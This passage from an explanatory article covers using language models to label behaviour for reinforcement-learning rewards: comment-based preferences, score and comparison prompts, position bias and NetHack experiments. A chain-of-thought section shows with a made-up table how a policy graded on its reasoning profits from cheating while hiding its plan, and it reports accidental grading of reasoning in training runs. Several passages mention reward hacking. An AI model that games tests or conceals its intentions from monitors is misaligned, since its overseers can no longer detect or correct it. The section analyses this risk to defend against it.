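where α₊ and α₋ set how much the comments count. The extra terms help because a preference constrains only a clip's total reward. If clip B beats clip A, the reward model can give the credit to any part of B, including a part that the person didn't care about. The comment indicates where the credit belongs.

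Twenty people used this method and another twenty gave preferences only. Each group judged 400 pairs. The policy trained with comments levelled off at a reward just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the policy trained on preferences alone. When participants in the first group had a preference, they explained it 61% of the time, so even partial commentary seems to have helped. In simulated tests, the method learned faster with 200 comparisons than ordinary preference learning did with 400. However, a program supplied the relevant features in those tests, so they don't test how well GPT-4 interprets comments.

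The researchers checked GPT-4's interpretations against one human labeller's. GPT-4 identified the right features 86% of the time, the right sentiment 77%, and the right choice of high or low 80%. The sample was probably small, since the exact percentages match 30, 27 and 28 correct answers out of 35.

GPT-4 does more damage when it adds a feature that the person never mentioned, which happened 11.5% of the time, than when it overlooks one. If it overlooks a feature, the reward model still learns from the preference, but if it adds one, the reward model learns from a reason that nobody gave. Most of the errors were consistent with the robot's general goal, which the prompt also described, so GPT-4 may have attributed the developer's aims to the participant.

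Another comment praised a robot for keeping its distance and moving slowly, but this time GPT-4 returned "negative, high" for speed. Both answers favour slow robots, but the first rewards the slowest part of the preferred clip, while the second penalises its fastest part. Two people with the same opinion could therefore train the reward model on different moments. The three features also can't capture some comments, such as a complaint that the robot startled someone by coming up from behind.

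### Images and video

The participants in that study watched videos, but the program that found the highlights used exact measurements from the simulator. A real kitchen has no simulator to supply the cup's position. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can compare a camera picture with a goal such as "put the cup on the desk" without anyone converting the scene into coordinates.

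Tu and colleagues object that embedding methods which compare a single image with the task sentence can't detect motion. If the image shows a robot arm beside an object, the reward is the same whether the arm is reaching for the object or moving away from it. Changes in the image that are irrelevant to the task can also change the reward. RoboCLIP, which they also describe, compares whole videos, which include motion, but it compares the policy's video with an expert's demonstration, so somebody must perform the task first.

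RL-VLM-F, from 2024, is closer to the labelling method because it asks a vision-language model to compare pairs of images. Tu and colleagues cite the cost of these repeated queries as one reason for using text instead. Their method needs the coordinates of the robot and the objects, which are readily available in a simulator but can be hard to obtain elsewhere, so which format is more practical depends on where the robot works.

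Two images can show some motion. If the gripper is 10 cm from the cup in the first and 6 cm in the second, it is probably approaching. Longer events need more frames, and each one adds to the cost. If a developer sends eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second clip, the frames are about 1.4 seconds apart, so a collision that lasts 0.3 seconds will fall between two of them roughly 80% of the time. Extra frames also won't help if the camera is in the wrong place. A gripper that stops between the camera and the cup can look as if it is holding the cup.

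### The policy's chain of thought

When the policy is a language model, its behaviour is already text, and the developer mainly has to decide how much of it to show the labelling model. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that checking this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

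It may therefore seem obvious that the labeller should read the reasoning too. A made-up example shows the danger. A policy has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and it earns a reward of 1 if the program passes and the labeller finds no cheating. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. The policy can also cheat by copying the expected answers into the program, which always passes the tests. A labeller that reads only the program catches this 40% of the time, while one that also reads an openly stated plan to cheat always catches it. The average rewards are:

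| Policy's behaviour | Labeller reads only the program | Labeller also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cheats and leaves out the plan | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the labeller reads the reasoning, the policy gets the most reward by cheating without writing down its plan. If the labeller reads only the program, cheating still raises the reward, but the policy gains nothing by hiding its plan. A separate monitor, whose findings don't affect the reward, can then read the plan and alert the developer, who can block, replace or more closely examine the flagged actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues more generally that the reasoning may contain information that the model has been trained to leave out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

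In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for the safety evidence developers should have before they continue training a frontier model with reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders, the labellers whose scores feed into the reward, should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to prevent models from evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

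OpenAI already had a policy against grading the reasoning, but broke it by accident. Earlier in 2026, it discovered that graders had received the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis, mostly agreed with it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood adds that Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. Limited exposure may do little visible harm, but these accidents don't show what would happen if a developer rewarded the reasoning deliberately and throughout training.

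Hiding the reasoning makes labelling harder, since the labeller has to recognise cheating from actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's guidelines also call for adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their training environment. For a coding policy, the labeller could receive the finished program, the commands that the policy ran and a list of the files it changed. The labeller could then spot an edit to the test file without seeing the reasoning.

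Hiding the reasoning from the labeller doesn't guarantee that it will stay informative, either. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that models with stronger initial training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also make models better at controlling what they write in it. These abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the OpenAI researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. A developer who hides the reasoning from the labeller therefore still needs to test throughout training whether a monitor can use it to detect misbehaviour.

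## Asking the model for a label or a preference

The prompt ends with a question. To train a policy to negotiate politely, the developer could ask whether a message is polite, ask for a politeness score from 1 to 10, or present two messages and ask which is more polite, with or without the option to answer "neither".

A language model answers by giving a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one, often the most probable. The developer can use only the chosen answer as the label or calculate the label from the probabilities, which also show how likely the other answers were.

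### Yes or no

A yes-or-no question suits tasks where many behaviours are equally good. When Lee and colleagues tested chatbots for harmlessness, they had people rate each response separately as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe and so hard to rank. A labeller choosing between two harmless replies faces the same difficulty.

Kwon and colleagues used only the written answer, but Gallego (2023), in *ZYN*, used the probabilities behind it. The labeller was Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, and it received a text followed by a question such as "Is this movie review positive?" Gallego first used the *logit* of "Yes" as the reward. A logit is the raw score that a model computes for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Training soon collapsed, because the policy raised the logits of related tokens such as "No" along with that of "Yes".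 The next version compared the two logits, v(Yes) and v(No):

r = exp(v(Yes)) / (exp(v(Yes)) + exp(v(No))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with "Yes" and "No" as the two competitors. If the logits are 5 and 3, the reward is about 0.88, and it stays at 0.88 if the policy raises both by 10.

One drawback is that the reward barely changes near its upper limit. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.09, although the probability of "No" falls to a tenth of what it was. Gallego suggested two alternatives. The first is the logarithm of r/(1 − r), which equals v(Yes) − v(No) and rises from 2.2 to 4.6 in this example. The second centres the reward on zero and scales it. With the settings from one experiment, 10 × (r − 0.5), it rises from 4.0 to 4.9. Gallego recommended choosing a version for each task.

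In that experiment, the policy was a small GPT-2 model that wrote movie reviews. The average probability that its reviews were positive, according to a separate sentiment classifier, rose from 0.59 before training to 0.99 afterwards. To keep the policy from producing degenerate text, Gallego added a second question, "Is this text too repetitive?", and rewarded the policy when the answer was "No". The two rewards counted equally.

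Bad text can score well when the labeller answers only one question. Gallego trained a policy with the question "Does this movie review sound professional?", and one of the policy's reviews scored 0.96 despite praising a film for having "quite a deal of skill development". The policy and the labeller were both far weaker than current models, but the question also didn't cover whether the review made sense.

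Yes-or-no questions take little compute because the labeller doesn't have to write anything. The developer needs only the logits for "Yes" and "No", and doesn't need a reward model. However, the probability of "Yes" reflects how confident the labeller is that a message is polite, not how polite it is. A short, courteous reply could already get 0.99, and the policy would then have almost nothing to gain from being more courteous.

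### A score from 1 to 10

A score asks about degree directly. For summaries, Lee and colleagues told the labeller that 1 meant "awful" and 10 meant "perfect", and they used the result as direct reward. They took the probability of each score, rescaled the ten probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the average

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

If the labeller gives a probability of 0.1 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.4 to 8, then s = 0.6 + 3.5 + 3.2 = 7.3. Lee and colleagues also rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, with 1 becoming −1 and 10 becoming 1, a score of 7.3 becomes (7.3 − 5.5)/4.5 = 0.4.

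The average can distinguish between responses that have the same most probable score. If a second response has probabilities of 0.4 for a score of 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.1 for 8, its most probable score is also 7, but its average is only 6.7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on response pairs with known human preferences. Across four labellers and several kinds of question, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

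Most of the benefit of averaging seems to come from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9, its most probable scores were tied for 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set. A tie counted as half a correct answer. The average scores picked the right response in 72% of the tied pairs, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or about 3.7 percentage points, out of a total improvement of 4 points (from 84.0% to 88.0%). Using a finer scale instead of averaging did not reduce ties. When GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99, its most probable scores were tied for 20% of pairs.

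Some companies don't give developers access to the probabilities. Gallego, for example, could not get them for GPT-3.5 Turbo and used its written ratings instead. Without the probabilities, a developer can ask for the score many times and average the answers, as the checklist researchers did with 25 samples per question. This approximates the average that the probabilities would give, but costs much more.

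### A choice between two

A labeller that compares two behaviours can judge one against the other, so it doesn't need a consistent idea of what each score means. Whether this helps depends on the labeller. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it chose between two responses and 88.0% when it scored each one separately. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, was right 79.3% of the time with separate scores and at best 74.2% with direct choices. When it read both responses together but scored each one, it reached 76.8%. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two texts at once takes a more capable model.

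Gallego made a different argument for judging responses separately. The same policy usually writes both responses to a prompt, so they tend to be similar in quality and hard to rank. A labeller that has to choose will still name a winner. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested this on 29 pairs of good responses, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as labellers. Each labeller compared every pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the labellers often preferred one response consistently. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10.

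Yagubyan interprets these results as a sign that comparisons exaggerate tiny differences, but comparisons could instead be detecting real differences that scores miss. Both responses averaged above 9 out of 10, so the scale had little room left to separate them. Without human judgements of the same pairs, the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) provides more direct evidence against comparisons. When a response contained irrelevant features that the labeller favoured, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for separate scores. This is a serious weakness in a training signal because the policy can learn to add such features.

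The wording also determines whether the labeller picks the better or the worse response. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues asked the labeller to choose the more harmful response, so they had to reverse the choice before using it as a preference. A developer who forgets this step will train the policy to produce harmful responses, and checking the labels for consistency won't reveal the mistake.

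To get a soft label, Lee and colleagues ended the prompt with "Preferred Summary=" and took the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a value of −0.4 stands for exp(−0.4), or 0.67. Suppose response A comes first, and the labeller gives −0.4 to "1" and −1.6 to "2". The two probabilities are 0.67 and 0.20. The remaining 0.13 belongs to tokens that don't answer the question, so the developer drops it and rescales the other two:

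P(A preferred) = exp(−0.4) / (exp(−0.4) + exp(−1.6)) = 0.67 / 0.87 = 0.77.

### Asking in both orders

Labellers often favour an option because of its place in the prompt, so developers commonly ask about each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time. Suppose A now comes second, and the labeller gives −0.6 to "1" and −0.9 to "2". The probability of A is exp(−0.9) / (exp(−0.6) + exp(−0.9)), or 0.43. In both orders, the labeller preferred whichever response came first.

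Lee and colleagues would average the two results and train on a soft label of 0.60 for A. Tu and colleagues, who used written answers instead of probabilities, would discard the pair because the choices contradict each other.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders makes a preference look weaker when position has a large influence on the answers. In this example, the log-probability of A is 1.2 higher than that of B when A comes first, and 0.3 lower when A comes second. If coming first always gives an option the same advantage, that advantage is 0.75 and the preference for A itself is 0.45. A preference of 0.45 corresponds to a probability of 0.61, almost the same as the average of 0.60. If the advantage were 3, the same preference would produce probabilities of 0.97 and 0.07, which average to 0.52.

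Discarding pairs costs more data but makes the remaining labels more accurate. The table gives Tu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini on four robot-arm tasks, with the imaginary trajectories included throughout:

| Task | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 63.1% | 72.3% | 36.7% |
| Open a door | 60.1% | 65.2% | 37.9% |
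| Unlock a door | 66.3% | 71.7% | 34.1% |
| Pull a handle | 61.1% | 67.7% | 37.4% |

The check can't catch a mistake that the labeller makes in both orders. On the door-unlocking task, GPT-4o-mini was right 66.3% of the time without the check. If its errors in the two orders were independent, it would be right in both orders for 44% of pairs and wrong in both for 11%, so about 79% of the labels that passed the check would be correct. The actual figure was 71.7%. The comparison is rough because the two accuracies come from separate training runs, but it suggests that many errors don't depend on the order.

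Tu and colleagues also tried keeping the contradictory pairs and labelling them as ties, at 0.5 to 0.5. This harmed the reward model, especially early in training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.5 pulls the two rewards together, which is wrong if one trajectory is much better and the labeller failed to notice. Discarding the pair lets the reward model learn the difference from other comparisons.

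Averaging may be safer for a labeller that rarely contradicts itself, such as the PaLM 2 model in Lee and colleagues' experiments, which chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs. When such a labeller does contradict itself, averaging gives the pair a soft label such as 0.60, which still gives some information about which response is better. Tu and colleagues' result is weak evidence against averaging probabilities, because they compared discarding only with fixed ties, and the experiments on averaging and discarding used different labellers and tasks.

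### Allowing "neither"

A developer can also let the labeller decline to choose. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) did this in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* for a policy that controls the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. Their labeller, GPT-4.1-nano, received the objectives and the overall goal, such as reducing emissions while keeping the number of vehicles let through at or slightly below its maximum. A program turned each traffic segment into text that listed the current light phase, the density and queue in each lane, the number of vehicles that had passed, and the carbon emitted.

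The labeller first described each segment separately and assessed how well it met the goal. It then compared the segments, using the raw descriptions and its own assessments. Finally, it answered "1" or "2" for the better segment, or "0" if it was unsure or found no difference. Zhao and colleagues dropped the zeros, which made up 44% of the labels on average. They did not repeat the query with the segments in reverse order, so they would have missed a consistent bias towards the first position.

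They tested the labels by measuring how a policy trained on them behaved. Traffic under this policy emitted about 65 grams of carbon per second, compared with about 60 under a policy trained on a hand-written formula, using the best of nine weightings the researchers tried. The two policies let through similar numbers of vehicles. In another test, the researchers changed only the goal in the prompt. When they asked for balanced traffic, the north-south and east-west roads had almost equal throughput. The north-south share rose to 58% when the prompt gave that road priority because of buses, and to 77% when it required high throughput there because of possible emergency vehicles. The labels therefore carried enough information to steer the policy, even after the researchers had discarded nearly half of them.

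The many zeros may be partly due to how Zhao and colleagues chose the pairs. They trained three reward models, drew 5,120 random pairs at a time, and sent the labeller the 1,024 on which the models disagreed most. These pairs are probably harder to judge than average. If the labeller does not judge them, the developer learns little about the cases where the reward models need improvement.

The answer "0" also covers two situations. If two segments are equally good, a label of 0.5 is correct and useful, because it trains the reward model to ignore the differences between them. If the labeller can't tell which is better, 0.5 may be badly wrong. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments had separate options for a tie and for "can't tell", and a language model could have them too. The developer could then train on the ties and discard only the pairs the labeller couldn't judge.

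How often a labeller answers "neither" depends on the model. On one robot task, Tu and colleagues found that GPT-4o called trajectories equal more often than GPT-4o-mini did and labelled more accurately. They saw this as a sign of caution when trajectories are similar. A weaker labeller may be more likely to guess, so a low share of "neither" answers doesn't mean the pairs were easy.

### Instructions, examples and reasoning

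The rest of the prompt also affects the answer. In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested several prompts with PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot responses. The short version simply asked which response was better. For summaries, the detailed version also defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Some prompts included labelled examples. Others asked the labeller to explain its thinking first, after which the researchers added the explanation to the prompt and asked for the choice. The table gives the agreement with human preferences:

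| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning, two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

For summaries, combining detailed instructions with reasoning raised zero-shot agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%. For helpfulness, the short prompt with reasoning worked best, and more detailed instructions didn't help. Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries are more complex to judge, so a definition helps the labeller more.

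Most of these differences are small. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 test pairs, so chance could move each figure by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Comparing two prompts on the same pairs is somewhat more precise, but a gap of half a point is still very little evidence of a real difference.

Examples helped only with harmlessness, and only when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. For summaries, eight examples reduced agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, a drop far too large to be chance. To check whether they had picked bad examples, the researchers ran the short prompt ten times with a different random example each time. The best run reached 76.1%, the same as with no example. They suspect that the labeller could already do the task and that the examples interfered. This supports zero-shot labelling, at least on familiar tasks such as summarising, though an unusual aim may still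 need examples.

Lee and colleagues also trained one policy on labels from the short zero-shot prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. A two-point gain in agreement may therefore be worth having, though one comparison isn't enough to show how much such gains usually matter.

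A labeller can reach the right choice through an incorrect explanation. One summary described a man's insecurity about his girlfriend's "lack of college graduation". One reason the labeller gave for rejecting this summary was that it said she had graduated, which was a misreading. The other summary was clearly better written, so the choice was reasonable, but a developer who trusted the explanation would have misunderstood the reason for it.

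Wang and colleagues found that asking a model for a brief explanation often made its scores less accurate. With average scores, prompts that didn't ask for one were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each RewardBench response separately, was right 72.7% of the time with an explanation and 79.3% without. When models chose directly between responses, explanations helped the smaller models, but GPT-4o did better without them on RewardBench.

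Their explanation is that a model settles on one answer as it writes its reasoning. Before reasoning, it might give one response a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. After writing three sentences in favour of the first, it will give that response nearly all the probability. For GPT-4o's direct choices on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. A developer who asks for reasoning and then calculates a soft label may therefore get little more information than a bare choice would give.

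Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each pair of summaries and averaged the resulting labels, which should restore some of the lost uncertainty. Agreement fell from 78.0% with a single explanation at a sampling temperature of 0 to 76.2% with 16 explanations at 0.3 and 72.8% with 16 at 1. Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable words, and the researchers suspect that higher settings produced worse explanations. One explanation written at a temperature of 1 cited a diagnosis as a strength of one summary when it appeared only in the other. The experiment doesn't show that averaging itself does harm, because it didn't compare one explanation with 16 at the same temperature.

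Yagubyan's experiment also used a temperature of 1, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the labeller's majority verdict on the same pair. The order of the responses varied at random, so some of these reversals may be due to position rather than chance. It took 11 votes for the majority to match the result of all 50 votes 95% of the time. Voting makes the verdict more stable, but it doesn't correct errors the labeller makes consistently, such as misinterpreting the task. In a smaller test on ten of the questions, switching to a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, which repeating one prompt would not reveal.

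These studies tested models that explain themselves briefly when prompted. The findings may not hold for the many newer models that are trained to reason at length before they answer. Their explanations may be more accurate, but longer reasoning could also leave even less uncertainty in the final answer. Wang and colleagues also tested Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained as a judge. Its average scores on RewardBench were right 64.6% of the time with reasoning and 75.2% without, so training a model to judge doesn't necessarily stop reasoning from making it less accurate. A developer with a newer labeller can run both prompts on the same human-labelled pairs, but would need several thousand pairs to detect differences as small as those Lee and colleagues found.

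## Turning the answers into a reward

A developer can train a reward model on the labeller's stored preferences, or query the labeller throughout training and use its scores as the reward (direct reward). A reward model takes much less compute to run than the labeller, but its scores become less reliable as the policy's behaviour changes.

### Fitting a reward model to the preferences

A single formula extends the penalty for bare choices to soft labels and ties. Let q be the labeller's probability that behaviour A is better than behaviour B, and let P(A) and P(B) be the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the reward model's current scores. The penalty for the pair, a loss known as cross-entropy, is

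loss = −q × ln P(A) − (1 − q) × ln P(B).

If the labeller chooses A, q is 1 and the second term disappears. If it answers "no preference", q is 0.5. A soft label gives q directly.

When the gap r(A) − r(B) widens slightly, the loss changes in proportion to P(A) − q. It therefore falls while P(A) is below q and rises once P(A) is above it. The lowest point is at a gap of ln(q / (1 − q)):

| Label for A | Reward gap with the lowest loss |
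|---|---|
| 0.50 ("no preference") | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 1.00 (bare choice) | None, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows |

A label of 0.90 therefore pulls the two scores more than five times as far apart as a label of 0.60.

The reward model gives each behaviour a single score, so it usually can't match every label. Suppose the labeller assigns a probability of 0.90 to A being better than B, B better than C, and A better than C. Matching the first two labels requires a score gap of 2.2 for each pair. That puts A and C 4.4 apart, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99 rather than 0.90. The best compromise has gaps of about 1.6, 1.6 and 3.3. If the labels instead form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, all three behaviours get the same score.

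Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains on its scores. If the policy is a language model, developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In Lee and colleagues' version, training maximises the average of

0.95 × reward − 0.05 × ln(p / p₀),

where p is the probability that the policy gives to its response and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to write a response, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15. This discourages the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well.

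A reward model that predicts human preferences more accurately doesn't always train a better policy. Lee and colleagues got a better summarization policy from the detailed prompt with reasoning than from the short prompt, even though the detailed prompt's reward model correctly predicted only 74.2% of held-out human preferences, compared with 77.9% for the short prompt's. They concluded that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people judge the result.

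### Stale reward models and the cost of direct reward

Developers usually train the reward model on responses from the initial policy. Suppose those responses are summaries of 100 to 160 characters, and longer ones tend to be better because they cover more of the post. The reward model may learn that longer is better. Once the policy starts writing 400-character summaries, the reward model may score them even higher, although the labeller would have objected to the padding. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Developers can periodically collect new labels and train a new reward model, but this is slow.

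Direct reward avoids the problem because the labeller's judgement doesn't depend on a sample of early behaviour, but it requires a query for every response. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiments, eight passes over roughly 117,000 training posts would take more than 900,000 scores, whereas the reward model needed labels for fewer than 92,000 pairs, each judged in both orders. Since a developer pays for those labels only once, they may also be able to afford a larger labeller.

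The difference is far greater in games. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) trained NetHack policies for two billion steps, which took about 20 hours. In that time, an 8-billion-parameter language model on its own GPU labelled about 810,000 game messages, or 0.04% of the agent's observations. At that speed, labelling every step separately would take about five and a half years.

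Lee and colleagues compared direct reward with a reward model on summarisation, using PaLM 2 XS, a small model the same size as the policy, as the labeller for both. People preferred the direct-reward policy's summaries to the reward-model policy's 60% of the time (56% after correcting for length). Against the model before reinforcement learning, people preferred the direct-reward policy 74% of the time (65% after the correction) and the reward-model policy 68% of the time (59% after the correction).

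Staleness may explain only part of the gap. For direct reward, PaLM 2 XS scored one summary at a time, but the reward model learned from its comparisons, which it made poorly. For 56% of pairs, it chose the same position even after the two summaries were swapped. A labeller with less position bias might have given the reward model better preferences and narrowed the gap.

To train for helpfulness, Lee and colleagues used one model both as the labeller and as the starting point for the policy. People preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's 66% of the time. A model's labels can therefore improve a policy that starts out as capable as the labeller.

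### Motif: learning from game messages

A developer might want a reward model even for a game that already has a score, such as NetHack. The player explores a dungeon that differs in every game, collects objects and fights monsters, and may need tens of thousands of steps to win. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained NetHack agents on a language model's preferences.

The researchers started with about 10 million screens from games played by policies at different stages of training. Between 10% and 20% of NetHack screens show a message such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" They drew 500,000 pairs of screens and gave only the messages to Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They prompted it to describe its knowledge of NetHack and the goal of the game, analyse the two messages, and choose the one more likely to show progress. It could also answer "None". If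 the reply contained no valid answer, they prompted the model once more, and dropped the pair if the second reply had none either. When the two messages were identical, they recorded "no preference" without prompting the model.

The researchers fitted a small neural network to these preferences with the loss described above. The network reads a message and returns a score, r, which they rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Before giving the score to the policy, they changed it as follows:

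reward = r / N³ if r is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise.

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, so the second appearance earns an eighth of the first reward and the third earns a twenty-seventh.

The cut-off at the median reduces noise, because an imperfect labeller's preferences don't rank every dull message reliably. It also discards some information. Kicking the agent's pet kitten produces some of the lowest scores, but after the cut-off the policy's reward for it is no lower than for bumping into a wall. The exact position of the cut-off made little difference to the results.

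The discount for repeated messages was essential. The labeller sensibly favoured messages about armour and weapons, which help a player survive. But the agent had no action for using them, and without the discount it got stuck in loops seeking them out. With the discount, opening the same door fifty times earns only about 1.2 times as much as opening it once.

Policies trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than policies trained on the score, and policies trained on a combination of the two scored higher still. The score gives points for going deeper into the dungeon, and policies trained on it hurried down before they were strong enough for the monsters there. Policies trained on the labeller's reward killed more monsters and survived longer. The score also gives points for killing the pet, and policies trained on it did so in 99% of games, compared with 33% for policies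 trained on the labeller's reward.

The labeller's judgements were important to this result. When Klissarov and colleagues gave every message a reward of 1 as a control, the agent performed far worse than Motif. On tasks that give a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, policies trained on the game's own reward never succeeded, while Motif made progress even without that reward. However, the combined reward led to reward hacking on a task about finding a character called the Oracle.

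Motif still depended on the score in two ways. The screens came from policies trained to maximise the score, and the standard prompt told the labeller to prefer agents that raise it, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. When the researchers removed this hint, the labeller had to infer the goal from its own knowledge of the game. Policies trained only on the labeller's reward still performed well, but they scored significantly higher when the prompt included the hint.

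They also removed screens from the better games. Performance fell very little when they kept only games with scores up to 700. It collapsed with a limit of 400, but that left only a few tens of thousands of pairs, so the cause may have been too little data rather than poor play.

On the third-level task, success rose with the size of the labeller, from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 13-billion and 70-billion versions. Zheng and colleagues later reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions on the score task or the Oracle task. The 8-billion version may already have contained enough knowledge to judge short messages from early in the game.

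Changing the task description changed the policy's behaviour. The researchers added two sentences to the prompt without the hint, one naming what to prefer and the other ruling out different ways to make progress. For gold, the first was "Prefer agents that maximize their gold", and the second told the labeller never to prefer agents that fought or went deeper. The table shows the change compared with the same prompt without the added sentences:

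| Behaviour in the added sentences | Change in that behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collect gold | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Go down the dungeon | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| Fight monsters | +150% | 140% to 161% |

The prompt about fighting had the side effect of making the reward model favour messages about attacking the pet dog, which had been among its least preferred under the standard prompt. The new sentences were instructions to the labeller to prefer combat, with no exception for the dog.

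### Comparing four kinds of reward

Motif tested one kind of reward in one game. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared four. The first was a reward model trained on preferences. The second was a direct score from 0 to 5. The third was reward code that a language model wrote, and the fourth was the similarity between embeddings of the observation and the goal. They used four settings:

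| Setting | What the agent does | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWob | Completes short tasks on web pages | The page's HTML code |
| Wordle | Guesses a hidden word from coloured hints | Text |
| NetHack | Explores a dungeon | Text |
| Meta-World | Moves a simulated robot arm | Images |

The labellers were open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. The policies received no reward from the environment. The researchers averaged every result over ten random seeds.

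Only the preference-based reward worked in all four settings. Direct scores did almost as well on MiniWob, where episodes are short and vary little, but fell far behind on NetHack. Code worked only where the environment provided quantities it could use, and embeddings did worst overall.

Zheng and colleagues showed how embeddings can fail by training NetHack agents on two opposite goals, "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". One method compared each message with the goal using embeddings that ignore word order. Because the two goals contain the same words, the agents behaved almost identically. When a labeller instead judged messages as helpful or unhelpful, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on fighting. Embeddings that take word order into account might separate these goals, but messages would still have to resemble the goal to earn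 a reward.

The 2024 comparison may understate how well direct scores can work. The labeller wrote a single number from 0 to 5, which produces many ties, and the researchers did not average over the probabilities of the possible scores. The preferences for Meta-World also seem to have come from separate judgements, because the researchers asked the labeller whether the first image satisfied the task and then whether the second did. At least in that setting, the advantage of preferences may have come from training a reward model on the answers rather than from comparing two images directly.

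Policies trained on the preference-based rewards also did slightly better than those trained on human-designed rewards, scoring 89.9 compared with 86.3 when averaged over the four settings. However, that average includes Meta-World results from after the researchers had given the labeller extra training. With the original labeller, the policy succeeded only 15% of the time on a Meta-World task that involved sweeping an object to a target. Training PaliGemma on about 100 images with captions from GPT-4o led to a large improvement.

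### Why preferences can make learning easier

When a policy succeeds after 80 steps, the training algorithm has to determine which of those steps helped. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. It is hardest when the only reward comes at the end, since most attempts then earn nothing.

Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Suppose an untrained policy finds the key in one episode out of ten, opens the door in a tenth of those episodes, and reaches the goal in a tenth of the episodes where it opened the door. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, the policy learns nothing about how to reach it from 999 episodes out of 1,000. Adding a reward for finding the key gives the policy something to learn from in one episode out of ten.

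The labeller can supply this intermediate reward because it has learned what keys are for. In the experiment, the preference-based reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. The policy reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by a policy with only the goal reward.

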